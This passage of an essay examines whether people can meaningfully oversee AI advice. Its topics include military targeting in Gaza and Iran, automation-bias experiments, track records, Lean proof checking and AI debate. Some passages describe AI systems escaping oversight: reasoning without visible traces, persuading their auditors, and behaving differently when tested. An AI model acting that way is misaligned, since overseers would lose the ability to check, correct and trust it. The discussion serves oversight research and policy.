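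Even with a lower error rate, AI can lead to more wrongful attacks because it can increase the total number of attacks. Suppose analysts nominate 50 targets in a month and get 10% wrong, while a system nominates 1,000 and gets 5% wrong. If the army attacks them all, wrongful attacks rise from 5 to 50. The army would need to compare what happens with and without the system, including the attacks it would otherwise never have made.

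A system's track record may also be unreliable. After an air strike, the dead may be impossible to identify, and the attacking side may count them as militants because its software labelled them that way. A system could appear 95% accurate on such figures when its true accuracy is much lower. Results from one conflict may be a poor guide to another, where people use their phones differently or militants live among different neighbours.

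The permissive reading still seems closer to the law, because the duty is to take feasible measures and the law has never required decision-makers to carry out every check themselves. Even under this reading, the army cannot count approval by someone who cannot judge the advice as an additional check, because it gives no assurance beyond the system's record. Any other feasible check remains compulsory, however good that record is. When no further check is feasible, the commander must still consider whether he knows enough to justify an attack.

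The rule on doubt also treats advice to attack differently from advice to hold back. If a system with a decent record warns that a family has moved into a building, the commander has a reason to delay even if he can't check the warning. If the system reports that the family has left and he can't check that either, the report does not justify an attack in the same way.

### What is known about Gaza

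Israel's armed forces have acknowledged using software called Habsora, or the Gospel, which recommends targets to intelligence staff. They described the aim as a complete match between the machine's recommendation and the identification a person makes. How carefully people reviewed the recommendations is disputed.

The most detailed allegations come from an April 2024 investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call, two Israeli and Palestinian news outlets, which interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said that staff often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, and that the army knew about 10% of the identifications were wrong.

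The army replied that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must independently examine whether each target meets the requirements of international law and its own rules. Outsiders have not been able to compare either account with the army's records.

If the officers' account is right, the 20-second check would have done little to reduce errors. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people on the list were wrongly marked, and 5 of those 100 were women. Checking that each target was male would remove those 5 and leave 95 wrong identifications among 995 people, so the error rate would fall from 10% to about 9.5%.

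People may also have been able to check the advice but not done so. The officers said the 10% figure came from staff who checked a random sample of several hundred targets by hand. If so, people could find mistakes given enough time. That would strengthen the legal case against the practice, because a more careful check was evidently feasible for at least some targets.

### Iran and the Anthropic dispute

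The US military has confirmed that it used AI in its 2026 war with Iran. In March Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that AI tools helped its forces sift through large amounts of data in seconds, and that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. The Washington Post, citing unnamed sources, reported that the military's Maven Smart System, which included Anthropic's model Claude, had suggested hundreds of targets and ranked them by importance. Cooper did not say in his statement how long people spent on each target or what they could check.

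At the start of the war, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than a hundred people, according to Iranian officials. The New York Times reported in March that a preliminary US military inquiry attributed the strike to outdated targeting data. The Times report did not establish that an AI system had nominated the school, though some people suspected that AI was to blame. Outdated data is a problem with or without AI, and a person may be able to detect it from a recent photograph without knowing how the target reached the list.

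Just before the war, Anthropic and the US Department of Defense were in a dispute over how the military could use Claude. In February 2026, as Villar notes, the company declined to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons. It also objected to mass surveillance of Americans. The department wanted permission to use the models for all lawful purposes, although its spokesman said it did not want weapons that operate without human involvement.

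The two sides disagreed very little about advice. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the military already used Claude for intelligence analysis and operational planning, and he did not object. The company's limit on weapons was similar to the Geneva definition. It excluded systems that select and attack targets with no human in the loop, but it would have allowed a person to approve Claude's recommendation in 20 seconds.

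Villar criticises this kind of limit for suggesting that the mere presence of a human is the main safeguard. The criticism is fair, but Anthropic had a practical reason for choosing this limit. A contract can prohibit a type of weapon fairly clearly, whereas a software company cannot easily find out whether a commander on a classified network understood the target he approved.

### The commander's few minutes

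The commander has a few minutes to decide whether to strike the building that the system recommends. The non-binding Geneva text probably does not cover the system, because a strike needs his approval. If he is American, the directive on human judgement applies to the weapon he fires but may not apply to the software that recommended the building. The duty to verify the target applies whether or not either document covers the software.

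He may be able to check the building even though he can't check the system's reasoning. A drone could show whether children are playing outside, and a list of protected sites could show whether the building is a clinic. Suppose the system recommends 100 buildings and is wrong about 10. A quick check finds signs of ordinary civilian use at 6 of those 10 and, misleadingly, at 9 of the other 90. If he cancels those 15 strikes, he attacks 85 buildings, 4 of them wrongly. If he cancelled 15 at random instead, he would wrongly attack 8.5 on average.

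A commander can check AI targeting advice if he has any information besides the recommendation itself. The duty to verify gives him a reason to look for that information, which makes it more useful here than rules that only require a human to approve. The duty does not require him to understand the software, though a reasonable commander would want to know its error rate and whether anyone had tested it in a similar place.

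If the drone is unavailable, the reason for the hurry matters. If rockets are being launched from the building at a nearby town, he may have to act on the information he has, and the launches are evidence he can assess. If the system's only output is that a militant leader is inside and will leave in five minutes, he has little other evidence. The opportunity may never come again, but that does not make the target any less doubtful. Unless the system's record is strong and relevant to this kind of target, the better view is that he should not attack.

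A breach would be hard to prove. Investigators would need to know what the commander saw, how long he had, which other checks were available and what his superiors knew about the system's mistakes. Most of this information would be secret, and the strike might have destroyed the rest. The International Criminal Court's statute has no separate crime of failing to verify a target, so prosecutors would usually have to show that he intentionally attacked civilians. A commander who sincerely believed a bad recommendation probably did not intentionally attack civilians, even if his state broke the law by giving him no way to check it.

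## Experiments on how well people oversee AI advice

Rules that give legal weight to a human check mostly assume that the checker can sometimes tell when the advice is wrong. Researchers can measure this ability by giving people a mix of correct and incorrect advice and counting how often they follow each. In most experiments, people can tell the two apart to some extent, but often not well enough for their overrides to improve on an accurate system. They also reject a good deal of correct advice.

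### Doctors given wrong advice

In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six fictitious patients in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Half received error-free recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports average diagnostic reasoning scores of 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

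The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. The flawed advice contained planted errors in three of the six cases. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the physicians with flawed advice got about 62% right on the cases with errors. They therefore avoided many of the errors, but not always by spotting them, since only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT at all, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

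Expertise makes a large difference when AI advice is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale after seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong.

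These results give approximate rejection rates, because a radiologist must have rejected a correct suggestion if their rating was wrong, and a wrong suggestion if their rating was correct.

| Radiologists | Right suggestions rejected | Wrong suggestions rejected | Correct ratings if 70% of suggestions are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 20% | at least 20% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 19% | at least 25% | 64% |
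| Very experienced | 18% | at least 46% | 71% |

The rates for wrong suggestions are minimums because a radiologist may have rejected a wrong suggestion and then chosen another wrong rating. Even so, the inexperienced group could barely check the suggestions, while the very experienced group could check them fairly well.

Although the researchers had made 30% of the suggestions wrong, only the very experienced radiologists did better than the suggestions alone, and only slightly. If 95% of the suggestions had been right and these radiologists had rejected right and wrong suggestions at the same rates as before, they would have rated only about 80% of the mammograms correctly. They would probably have overridden a better system less often, but they would have had to override it far less often to avoid being less accurate than the system alone.

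### Good advice that people ignore

Experiments that plant errors in AI advice may make people look more gullible than they are at work. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI assistant in ordinary consultations at 16 clinics in Kenya. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma in medicine, see most of the patients there. The assistant analysed an officer's notes during the consultation and showed a red alert if it detected a critical problem.

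A panel of family physicians reviewed 1,000 of the outputs with red alerts and judged 918 of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. Even if those 232 included all 82 outputs that the panel rated less highly, the officers ignored at least 150 good ones. The panel thought the officers' decision to follow the advice or not was unjustified in 716 cases.

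The trial did not establish why the officers ignored so much good advice. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes, so lack of time may be part of the reason. The assistant improved the officers' notes and treatment plans, but it did not significantly change the rate of treatment failure within two weeks, which was about 2% with or without it. Nobody knows whether patients would have done better if the officers had followed more of the advice.

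Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) also found that people under-reacted to AI advice in an online fact-checking experiment. They attribute this more to people's overconfidence in their own judgement than to distrust of the AI. Participants also made less effort when the AI was confident, so the same person can give an AI's advice too little weight and still check it too little.

### What the measured rates do to a veto

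The human judgements that Berger and colleagues pooled can be compared directly with the earlier calculation of what a veto is worth. When people disagreed with the AI, they accepted 34% of its right advice and 20% of its wrong advice. For a single overseer with these rates, sensitivity would be

d′ = z(0.34) − z(0.20) ≈ 0.43

where z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. This is above zero, so the advice was not uncheckable, but it is low.

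Suppose the questions are yes-or-no and the AI is right in a share r of the disagreements. Someone who always follows the AI gets r of them right. An overseer with the pooled rates gets

0.34r + 0.80(1 − r)

The overseer's case-by-case judgement is better than always following the AI only if r is below about 0.55, and better than always ignoring it only if r is above about 0.37. Outside that fairly narrow range, one of these fixed policies does better.

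In the bank example, the system is right 95% of the time and the officer 80%. If they make mistakes independently, they disagree in 230 of 1,000 cases, and the system is right in 190 of these, or 83%. An officer with the pooled rates would get only about 97 of the 230 right. The bank would then get about 857 correct results, compared with 950 if it always followed the system. Real officers might learn to trust such an accurate system more, so these figures illustrate what the rates imply and are not a forecast.

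### Fair and unfair advice on hiring and lending

The experiment closest to the bank officer's job comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, either alone or with advice from one of two AI systems. The "fair" system ignored gender and nationality, whereas the "generic" system used both and favoured men and Germans.

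The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers could therefore base each professional's pay on how an applicant that professional chose had performed.

The professionals followed the generic system as often as the fair one, even though the researchers had told them that relying on the generic system might lead them to discriminate. Without AI, they tended to favour women. The fair system removed this preference, and the generic system turned it into discrimination against women. The generic system also led them to discriminate against Italians, and the fair system did not reduce bias by nationality.

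Yet the professionals did not follow either system closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher than the other's, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that they observed algorithm aversion, not automation bias. But a system that only weakly influences each choice can still change who gets hired or funded overall if it always pushes in the same direction.

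This is evidence against the idea that overseers will correct a flaw once they know about it. But the experiment did not test whether the professionals could recognise individual bad recommendations, and they earned money for picking good performers, not for being fair. In follow-up interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted more guidance on when to override the AI, and complained that they got no feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

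### Friend or enemy

Experiments on military judgement are rarer. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university. The comparison group came from an earlier nine-country survey of 9,000 adults, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023).

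Each participant had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave them advice, which was right or wrong at random, and they could change their answer. When the AI gave wrong advice in the easier rounds, cadets switched to the wrong answer 8.3% of the time and members of the public 18.2%, after adjustment for factors such as age, sex and practice scores.

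This result is mildly encouraging, but the cadets were earning a little course credit, so they faced much lower stakes than someone deciding whether to shoot a person down. The two groups also took the test three years apart, and participants were not randomly assigned to military training, so the training may not explain the difference.

The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6% when told that testing was still going on. The public hardly distinguished between the two descriptions. The "tested" advisers in the experiment were no more accurate than the others, so trusting them more did not help the cadets spot bad advice. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response to the descriptions as a sign that their trust is well calibrated. That may be true outside the laboratory, where tested systems should be better.

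Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets and the public rejected correct advice about 45% of the time, but this figure is probably much too high as a measure of aversion. It appears to include people who had already given the right answer and so had no reason to switch. The cadets' figure is a share of 516 rounds, close to the roughly 524 expected in total from 236 cadets with five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of nine conditions. The count therefore cannot have left out many cadets who already agreed with the AI.

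### Are people and AI better together?

Many earlier studies tested whether a person working with an AI does better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, the combination did worse than the better of the two. It tended to outperform the person alone when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

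*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examines the same experiments and argues that this result is too pessimistic, because most of the experiments gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Human–AI combinations did relatively better in experiments that told participants the right answer after each case. Explanations from the AI tended to help when participants also received this feedback, and were associated with worse results when they did not.

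That makes sense, because people can't learn which explanations to distrust unless they find out which ones accompanied mistakes. A bank could give its officers this feedback about loans it granted, although it might take years. The minister with a recommended strategy would probably never get such feedback.

### Second opinions and other aids

Changing what the overseer sees can also help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomised trial in which 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of them deliberately wrong. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. For each case, this group saw an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour, based on the average judgement of three other models from different families. The group scored 7.6 percentage points higher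 than the physicians who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The trial did not test the two aids separately. The traffic light probably mattered more, since a benchmark score is the same for every case and cannot show which recommendation is wrong. If so, the physicians benefited largely because the other models detected errors in ChatGPT's recommendations. The researchers had planted these errors, so the other models may have detected them more easily than ChatGPT's own mistakes, which those models might also make.

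Agreement between AI systems can also mislead people. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), human teams played a question-answering game with the help of two AIs. Overall, they gave up a correct answer for a wrong one only 1.7% of the time and missed only 3.9% of the chances to benefit from the AIs' help. But when both AIs agreed on a wrong answer, teams abandoned correct answers more than 10% of the time. When a team was wrong and one of the AIs agreed with it, the team missed the other AI's correct advice 64.5% of the time. Levy's worry about novices who count agreeing experts seems to apply to these teams.

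Training aimed at people's own biases may help a little. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports a University of Washington experiment in which participants chose job candidates after seeing racially biased suggestions from a simulated AI. Their choices tended to follow the AI's bias. The bias fell by 13% when they first took a test of their own unconscious associations.

### Experiments need an answer key

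Experimenters can count people's mistakes only if they know the right answers. In the trials with physicians, the researchers planted the errors themselves, and in the Kenya study, a panel of doctors judged the advice. These experiments therefore measure whether people catch errors that some capable person could catch.

Kahn and colleagues' analysis of automation bias left out the harder rounds, in which participants could not verify the advice because part of the aircraft was hidden. This was reasonable, since following advice that one cannot check is not obviously a bias. But those rounds most resembled the situation of a commander who cannot check a recommended target.

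Real outcomes can show which decisions were right even when no expert could. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, nobody could have learned from an applicant's file how many sums the applicant would solve, but the researchers had the results. The experiment therefore comes closer to testing how people handle advice they cannot check. Its professionals earned no more with AI than without it. The method works only for decisions whose results arrive soon and are easy to score, so it could not test how well a minister judges strategies.

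The experiments probably overstate how well people would oversee advice beyond human ability. The inexperienced radiologists knew the least about the task and were the worst at noticing errors, and an overseer of a superhuman adviser is in a similar position. Several experiments also made a third or half of the advice wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation bias errors with an aid that is consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. An overseer who has seen 200 good recommendations in a row may check the next one less carefully.

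But laboratory tests can also underestimate overseers. Gaudeul and colleagues deliberately gave their AI systems only information that the professionals could also see. In a real bank, the officer may know something that the system does not. An experiment that gives both the same information leaves out this advantage, which is one of the best reasons to have an overseer.

The evidence gives little reason to expect that people can oversee a more capable adviser by reading its advice and thinking hard. It does not show that they can never oversee one, partly because some answers are much easier to test than to find.

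### Advisers that outperform their overseers

A few studies include AI systems that are clearly better than the people using them. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a 2024 trial with 50 physicians, access to a language model did not significantly improve diagnostic reasoning, even though the model working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who used only conventional resources. Both the models and doctors' experience with them have changed a great deal since then.

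More recent medical evidence seems to support this. Medical Economics reports on an August 2026 essay in JAMA, which argues that where AI alone consistently does better than people alone, it also does better than people and AI together. The override calculation predicts this result when overseers can't identify errors reliably enough. This doesn't mean a hospital should remove its doctors, because average accuracy doesn't account for rare disasters or who is responsible for them.

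People may not catch an AI's errors even when the AI itself is unsure. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. The model was wrong on 76 of them, so an overseer would have been right to reject most of its answers. Seeing the model's outputs made people considerably more accurate on the questions it got right, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy on the ones it got wrong, where they adopted its answer more often than not.

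### Persuasive arguments and hidden reasoning

An overseer who can't test an answer may try to judge it by the reasoning behind it or the arguments for it. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which makes visible reasoning a weaker basis for oversight.

The arguments are a doubtful guide too, since AI systems have become very good at persuading people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and people tried to win members of the public over to a position on UK policy through text conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had spent about eight hours on paid preparation. The AI still moved opinion 4.6 points further on a 100-point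 scale. Among people who started out opposed, 48% supported the position after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders.

The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from how much information it can supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. A loan officer with ten minutes could not check many of the claims in a few 294-word replies, even if each claim was easy to look up.

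Hackenburg and colleagues warn that an AI system with the wrong aims could use persuasion to influence the people who audit it. Knowing about the subject offered only modest protection, as the AI led human persuaders by 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and by 7.0 points among those who knew less. However, the participants were not overseeing anything, and the study did not compare how persuasive the AI was when it was right and when it was wrong. The debaters had also picked positions they expected to argue well, so the AI may not have had to defend weak ones.

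## What could stand in for the overseer's own judgement

An overseer who cannot tell good advice from bad may have other grounds for following or refusing it. The system may have a long record of being right. A computer may be able to check its work, or a second AI may point out its mistakes. An institution can also decide in advance which systems its staff may rely on, and for what. How well these substitutes work depends on the kind of decision, and some satisfy the laws on human oversight more easily than others.

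### Track records

Goldman thought that a track record might be the best evidence a novice can have about an expert. How much it proves depends on the number of cases. Suppose a system makes a certain serious error with probability p in each case, and the cases are independent. The chance of n cases in a row without that error is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A dangerous system can have a lucky run, so the useful question is how large p could be before a clean run of that length became very unlikely, say less than 5%. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

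n · ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

If a check of n cases finds no errors, the 95% upper confidence limit p on the error rate satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. A bank that finds no errors in 300 cases can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. To say the same of a rate of 1 in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 cases without an error. If one error turns up, the limit rises to about 4.7/n.

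A bank that decides 1,000 applications a month would take two and a half years to collect 30,000 cases, and longer to see who repaid. A minister who faced ten serious disputes a year would need 3,000 years to collect as many, even if somebody could say which strategies had been right.

A clean record does little to rule out rare disasters. If a system's advice leads to a disaster once in 1,000 cases, it has a 74% chance of getting through 300 cases without one. Suppose that each of the other 999 recommendations does one unit of good and the disaster does 5,000 units of harm. The system then does more harm than good overall, but about three in four organisations using it would see only benefits in their first 300 cases.

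The calculation also assumes that future cases will resemble past ones. If a bank made 300 loans in one town during a boom and nobody defaulted, those loans were not 300 independent tests, because the same healthy economy protected every borrower. The record would be a poor guide to how many borrowers would default if the town's largest employer closed.

A system may also behave differently when someone is testing it. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution only while the test lasted. Repeating the test would not have revealed how much those cars polluted on the road. An organisation can partly avoid this problem by judging a system only on its advice in real decisions, but the system could still give good advice on a thousand small loans and bad advice on the one large loan that could ruin the bank.

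The laws give track records some weight but seldom let them replace a person. Under the AI Act, accuracy figures and monitoring across many cases can support effective oversight, but the deployer must still assign an overseer. Under the GDPR, an officer's signature does not count as a meaningful review just because the system has an excellent record. American device regulation is the most accommodating, since evidence of performance can replace an explanation.

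### Proofs that a computer can check

On 18 October 2026, an OpenAI model proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. By the next day, OpenAI had a version in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破* (杨, 2026). So someone who could not follow the argument could still find out whether it was valid.

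Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof goes all the way down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic, and that a computer normally checks it. Writing one used to be extremely slow. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that AI had produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days.

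With enough computing power, a checker of this kind accepts valid formal proofs and rejects practically all invalid ones. The person running it gets nearly perfect discernment without needing to understand the proof.

People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. Lean would reject any attempted proof of this false statement, but a different mistake could produce a true statement that is much easier to prove than the real theorem.

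Such mismatches occur in practice. In October, OpenAI released 290 results with Lean code, and the Xena blog estimates that for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. Checking the statement can also be a large job. For an AI-generated proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a famously long theorem in algebra, the relevant definitions run to about 5,600 lines. The blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the difficult ones carefully. Lean has also had a soundness bug, meaning one that could let it accept an invalid proof.

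A machine check doesn't give anyone an understanding of the result either. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and says the company asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them. OpenAI announced a result in quantum physics on the same day. 杨 reports that Lean had checked the mathematics and computer-science results, but the physics result went to human experts, including Nobel laureates.

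### Why a strategy has no proof checker

A proof checker needs a precise statement, and "the minister should impose sanctions" is not one. Someone would first have to specify how much economic damage is acceptable for a given chance of a settlement, and people who agree on all the facts may disagree about that. The recommendation also depends on how another government will react, which does not follow from any axioms.

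A target recommendation has a clearer meaning, because the law defines a military objective. The difficulty is checking the facts. A program might prove that, if its map is accurate, the blast from a certain bomb will not reach the nearest school. It cannot prove that the map is accurate, and the proof would still be valid if the school had moved last month.

Software can still check parts of such advice. It can confirm that a budget adds up, that a loan recommendation used the applicant's current salary, or that a building is not on a list of protected sites. These checks are useful and would fit well among the oversight measures that a provider builds in under Article 14. But an overseer may come to treat a passed arithmetic check as approval of the whole recommendation.

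### AI systems that argue or criticise

Where no formal check exists, a second AI could look for mistakes in the first one's advice. In AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a less capable judge picks the winner. The hope is that a judge who could not find a flaw alone will recognise it when the opposing AI points it out.

Debate is usually compared with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for one answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a judge in consultancy. In earlier experiments, judges did worse with a single adviser than with a debate. However, the researchers made the adviser defend the wrong answer half the time, and a bank would not normally keep a system that did so.

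Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate with non-experts, using questions about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Participants chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half started with a false belief about the general topic. The researchers also tested AI judges.

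| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41% | 58% |
| People, single AI adviser | 51% | 49% |
| Groups of people, debate and weighted vote | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85% | 79% |

The improvement for people is real, but their accuracy is still not far above the 50% they would get by guessing. Someone who is right 58% of the time should not overrule an adviser who is right 95% of the time. Debate looks more useful when two good systems disagree and nobody has a strong reason to prefer either. Carro and colleagues also say the benefit carries over to related questions, but that increase, from 51% to 58%, was not statistically significant.

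The results for AI judges were mixed, and the fall for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), an earlier experiment, found that debate also helped people judge claims about COVID-19 better than a single adviser did. Its AI judges, which played the part of people with particular beliefs, were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for its human judges. The two studies are compatible, because an AI judge can be more accurate than a person and still gain little from a debate.

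*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether a critic could help AI judges assess stronger models' answers to programming and logic problems. The critic could agree or disagree with each answer. In three of five pairings of models, it reduced the judge's acceptance of wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points and hardly changed how often the judge rejected right ones. In those pairings, the judge became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, whereas a general warning only makes an overseer more suspicious of everything.

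In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge summarised the critic's objections without checking them. Elasky and colleagues also found that one independent critique did about as well as a longer exchange. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and all the judges were AI models.

A critic's usefulness to a human overseer depends heavily on whether she can check its claims. If the claim is that the system used last year's salary and that the new payslip is on page 30, the loan officer can look at page 30, even though she could not check the advice as a whole. If the claim is that the system gives too much weight to employment history, she can't evaluate either the advice or the criticism of it.

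Another approach asks the AI systems to work out their disagreement together. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) found that this did better than debate for the weakest AI judges, by 6.3% on average, but slightly worse for stronger ones. Weak judges may find an agreed answer easier to follow than two clever arguments. But they may also be too ready to believe it, like the human quiz teams that abandoned correct answers when both their AI helpers agreed on a wrong one.

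### Is it still oversight by natural persons?

Article 14 requires that "natural persons" (human beings) can effectively oversee a high-risk system. It expressly allows interface tools to help them, and nothing in it excludes a tool that uses AI. The officer who turns to page 30 because an AI critic flagged it is clearly still overseeing the system.

It is harder to say this of an officer who refuses a recommendation whenever the critic shows a red light but can't judge either the recommendation or the critic. One AI is checking another, and she passes on the result. The two systems together may well be more accurate than the first alone, but a person contributes mainly by choosing the critic, testing it and watching the results over many cases. Whether that is enough depends on the same disputed question of whether Article 14 requires people to oversee the system as a whole or its individual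 outputs. The answer is clearer for biometric identification, because two people must verify a match and an AI can't be one of them.

A critic can also save the overseer time. Suppose a system gets 50 of 1,000 recommendations wrong, and a critic flags 30 of these along with 48 correct ones. An officer who spends ten minutes on every file needs about 167 hours. If she spent that time on only the 78 flagged files, she would have about two hours for each, which may be long enough to check advice that she could not check in ten minutes. The other 20 errors would go through unreviewed.

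Under this arrangement, the 922 applicants whose files the critic did not flag would receive decisions with no human involvement, so Article 22 of the GDPR would apply to any of these decisions that significantly affected them. The bank would need to rely on one of the exceptions and let them ask for a review. That could still be better for them than ten minutes with an officer who cannot judge the recommendation, but a bank that wanted to avoid Article 22 would send every file to the officer.

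### Deciding before anyone uses the system

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, proposed moving the main safeguard to an earlier stage. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that people are mostly unable to do the oversight the policies expect. He also found that the policies make flawed algorithms look acceptable, because an agency can answer any criticism by pointing out that a human makes the final decision.

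Green would shift the burden to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, a public agency would have to do two things:

1. justify using an algorithm for that decision at all, and show evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works;
2. submit this justification to democratic review, and wait for approval.

When people cannot check the advice, the requirement for evidence is the valuable part. A benefits office that wanted its case handlers to oversee a fraud detector would first have to test whether they could tell good flags from bad ones. If they could not, it would have to find another safeguard or give up the plan. Because the office would need this evidence before using the detector, an inspector would not have to prove afterwards that a particular case handler had failed.

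Article 27 of the AI Act requires some deployers, including public bodies and banks that score consumers' credit, to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. They must describe their human oversight, but they do not have to show experimentally that it works or obtain democratic approval.

Green's proposal has drawbacks. Patients or claimants would go without a good system while it awaits approval. An agency may also test its overseers on easy errors and present the result as proof that oversight works. And a government could hardly produce evidence that its minister can judge an AI system's strategies, so a strict version of the rule would forbid using them. Green would probably accept that result, because he wants agencies to consider not using an algorithm at all.

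Johann Laux, writing alone before the two joint papers on the AI Act, had a similar worry about overseers but took a different approach. Because democracies do not assume that officials are competent and honest, they hold elections, publish decisions and let courts review them. Laux calls this *institutionalised distrust* and applies it to the people who oversee AI. His six principles are justification, periodic mandates, collective decisions, limited powers, accountability before the courts, and transparency. A bank that followed them might rotate its overseers, require them to give reasons, send difficult cases to a panel, and have someone outside the lending department review the panel's record.

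These measures deal well with overseers who are lazy, biased or under pressure from their employer, but less well with overseers who lack knowledge. A panel of five people who can't evaluate a recommendation has very little knowledge to pool, and asking each of them for reasons may only produce well-written arguments for agreeing with the machine. The institution can still do things an individual officer cannot, such as following up thousands of loans, planting errors to test its staff, or paying an outsider to attack the model.

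### Who takes the blame

Without such an institution, responsibility tends to fall on whoever signed. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest human may take the blame, protecting the technology and the company behind it, despite having little control over what happened. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the crew lost control. Public discussion focused on the pilots' errors, although automation had left them with little practice for such an emergency.

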